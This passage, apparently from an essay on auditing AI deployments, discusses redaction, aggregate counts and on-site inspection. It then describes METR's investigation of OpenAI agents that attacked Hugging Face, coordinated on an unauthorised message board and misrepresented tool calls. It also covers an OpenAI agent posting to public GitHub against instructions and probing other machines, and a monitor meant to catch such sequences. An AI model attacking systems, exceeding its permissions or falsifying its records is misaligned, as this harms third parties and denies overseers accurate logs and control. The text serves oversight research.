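Operators can reduce the conflict by not sending the conversations anywhere, and govllm runs its judges on the operator's own computers for this reason. The GDPR sets conditions for sending personal data abroad but doesn't forbid all outside processing, so Dussert goes too far in calling local judging a regulatory necessity. A company with modest computers can also run only small judges, and the four that Dussert tested were unreliable.

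If evidence has to leave the company, the company can redact it, but the recipient then has to trust that nothing important is missing. An independent reader who has seen the full version can help by stating publicly whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

Aggregate reports replace conversations with counts. The shop could publish monthly counts of sessions, erasure requests, alerts, confirmed breaches and sessions that people reviewed. An auditor could check the arithmetic but not whether the labeller had classified a message correctly. Small counts can also reveal personal information, as when a town's figure for erasure requests covers only one customer.

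Rao and colleagues discuss a more detailed form of aggregation in Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying patterns in how people use its models. Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and acknowledge that the tool can't definitively determine what a user intended.

Another remedy is to let an auditor read full sessions in the shop's office and leave with findings but no customer messages. The auditor could check individual labels better this way than with redacted records or counts, but everyone else has to trust the auditor, and the shop decides what to make available.

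### What METR could reconstruct at OpenAI

The most detailed recent example of such an inspection came after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders could learn from the records.

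OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could also see how agents gave each other tasks and why some took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assignment, which a table of verdicts or monthly counts would not have revealed.

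To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

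For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a much larger set for the third visit. METR says the later visits substantially deepened its understanding, which suggests that a single short inspection can miss a lot.

In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately misrepresented tool calls. The falsifications that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out that agents had also altered logs without leaving a trace. A hash chain can't detect entries that were false from the start, so the recording software has to run where the agent can't influence it.

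The amount of text was another obstacle. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

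OpenAI also limited what METR could publish. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the visit, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's report says at the start that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

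The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether it could happen again. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also identify what in training caused the behaviour and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would address those causes, which could take weeks or months.

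In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, who are independent specialists working inside each company. The value of these promises depends on the terms. METR's team could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI had to agree to the questions. An embedded evaluator with direct access to the logs could choose their own samples, including from periods with no reported incidents. They would also need the right to publish findings the company disliked.

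### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. An embedded evaluator could check this account.

In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it also submitted them to a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

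OpenAI's earlier controls judged each action separately. It found that a series of steps can each look acceptable and still lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The shop's erasure rule needs a trace for the same reason. The new monitor therefore reads the whole sequence of actions and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. Asking the user is fast, but the user wants the task finished and may approve too readily. A company could reduce this risk by also sending serious alerts to a second person.

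OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines assigned to its user and tried but failed to reach machines belonging to other employees, which a security officer might consider more serious. OpenAI notes that the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the recreated situations, which makes the results harder to compare.

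OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It did not publish the detection rate, the false alarm rate or the number of sessions. It described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and said it was working to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were probably common enough to be a nuisance. The absence of known circumventions is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because the monitor could have missed some. An embedded evaluator could provide stronger evidence by reviewing a random sample of sessions in which the monitor raised no alarm.

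The GitHub submission, the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face all happened during evaluations. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new monitor covers evaluation runs. A company that monitors its employees' sessions but not its test runs leaves some model activity unchecked, like a shop whose overnight email script bypasses the gateway.
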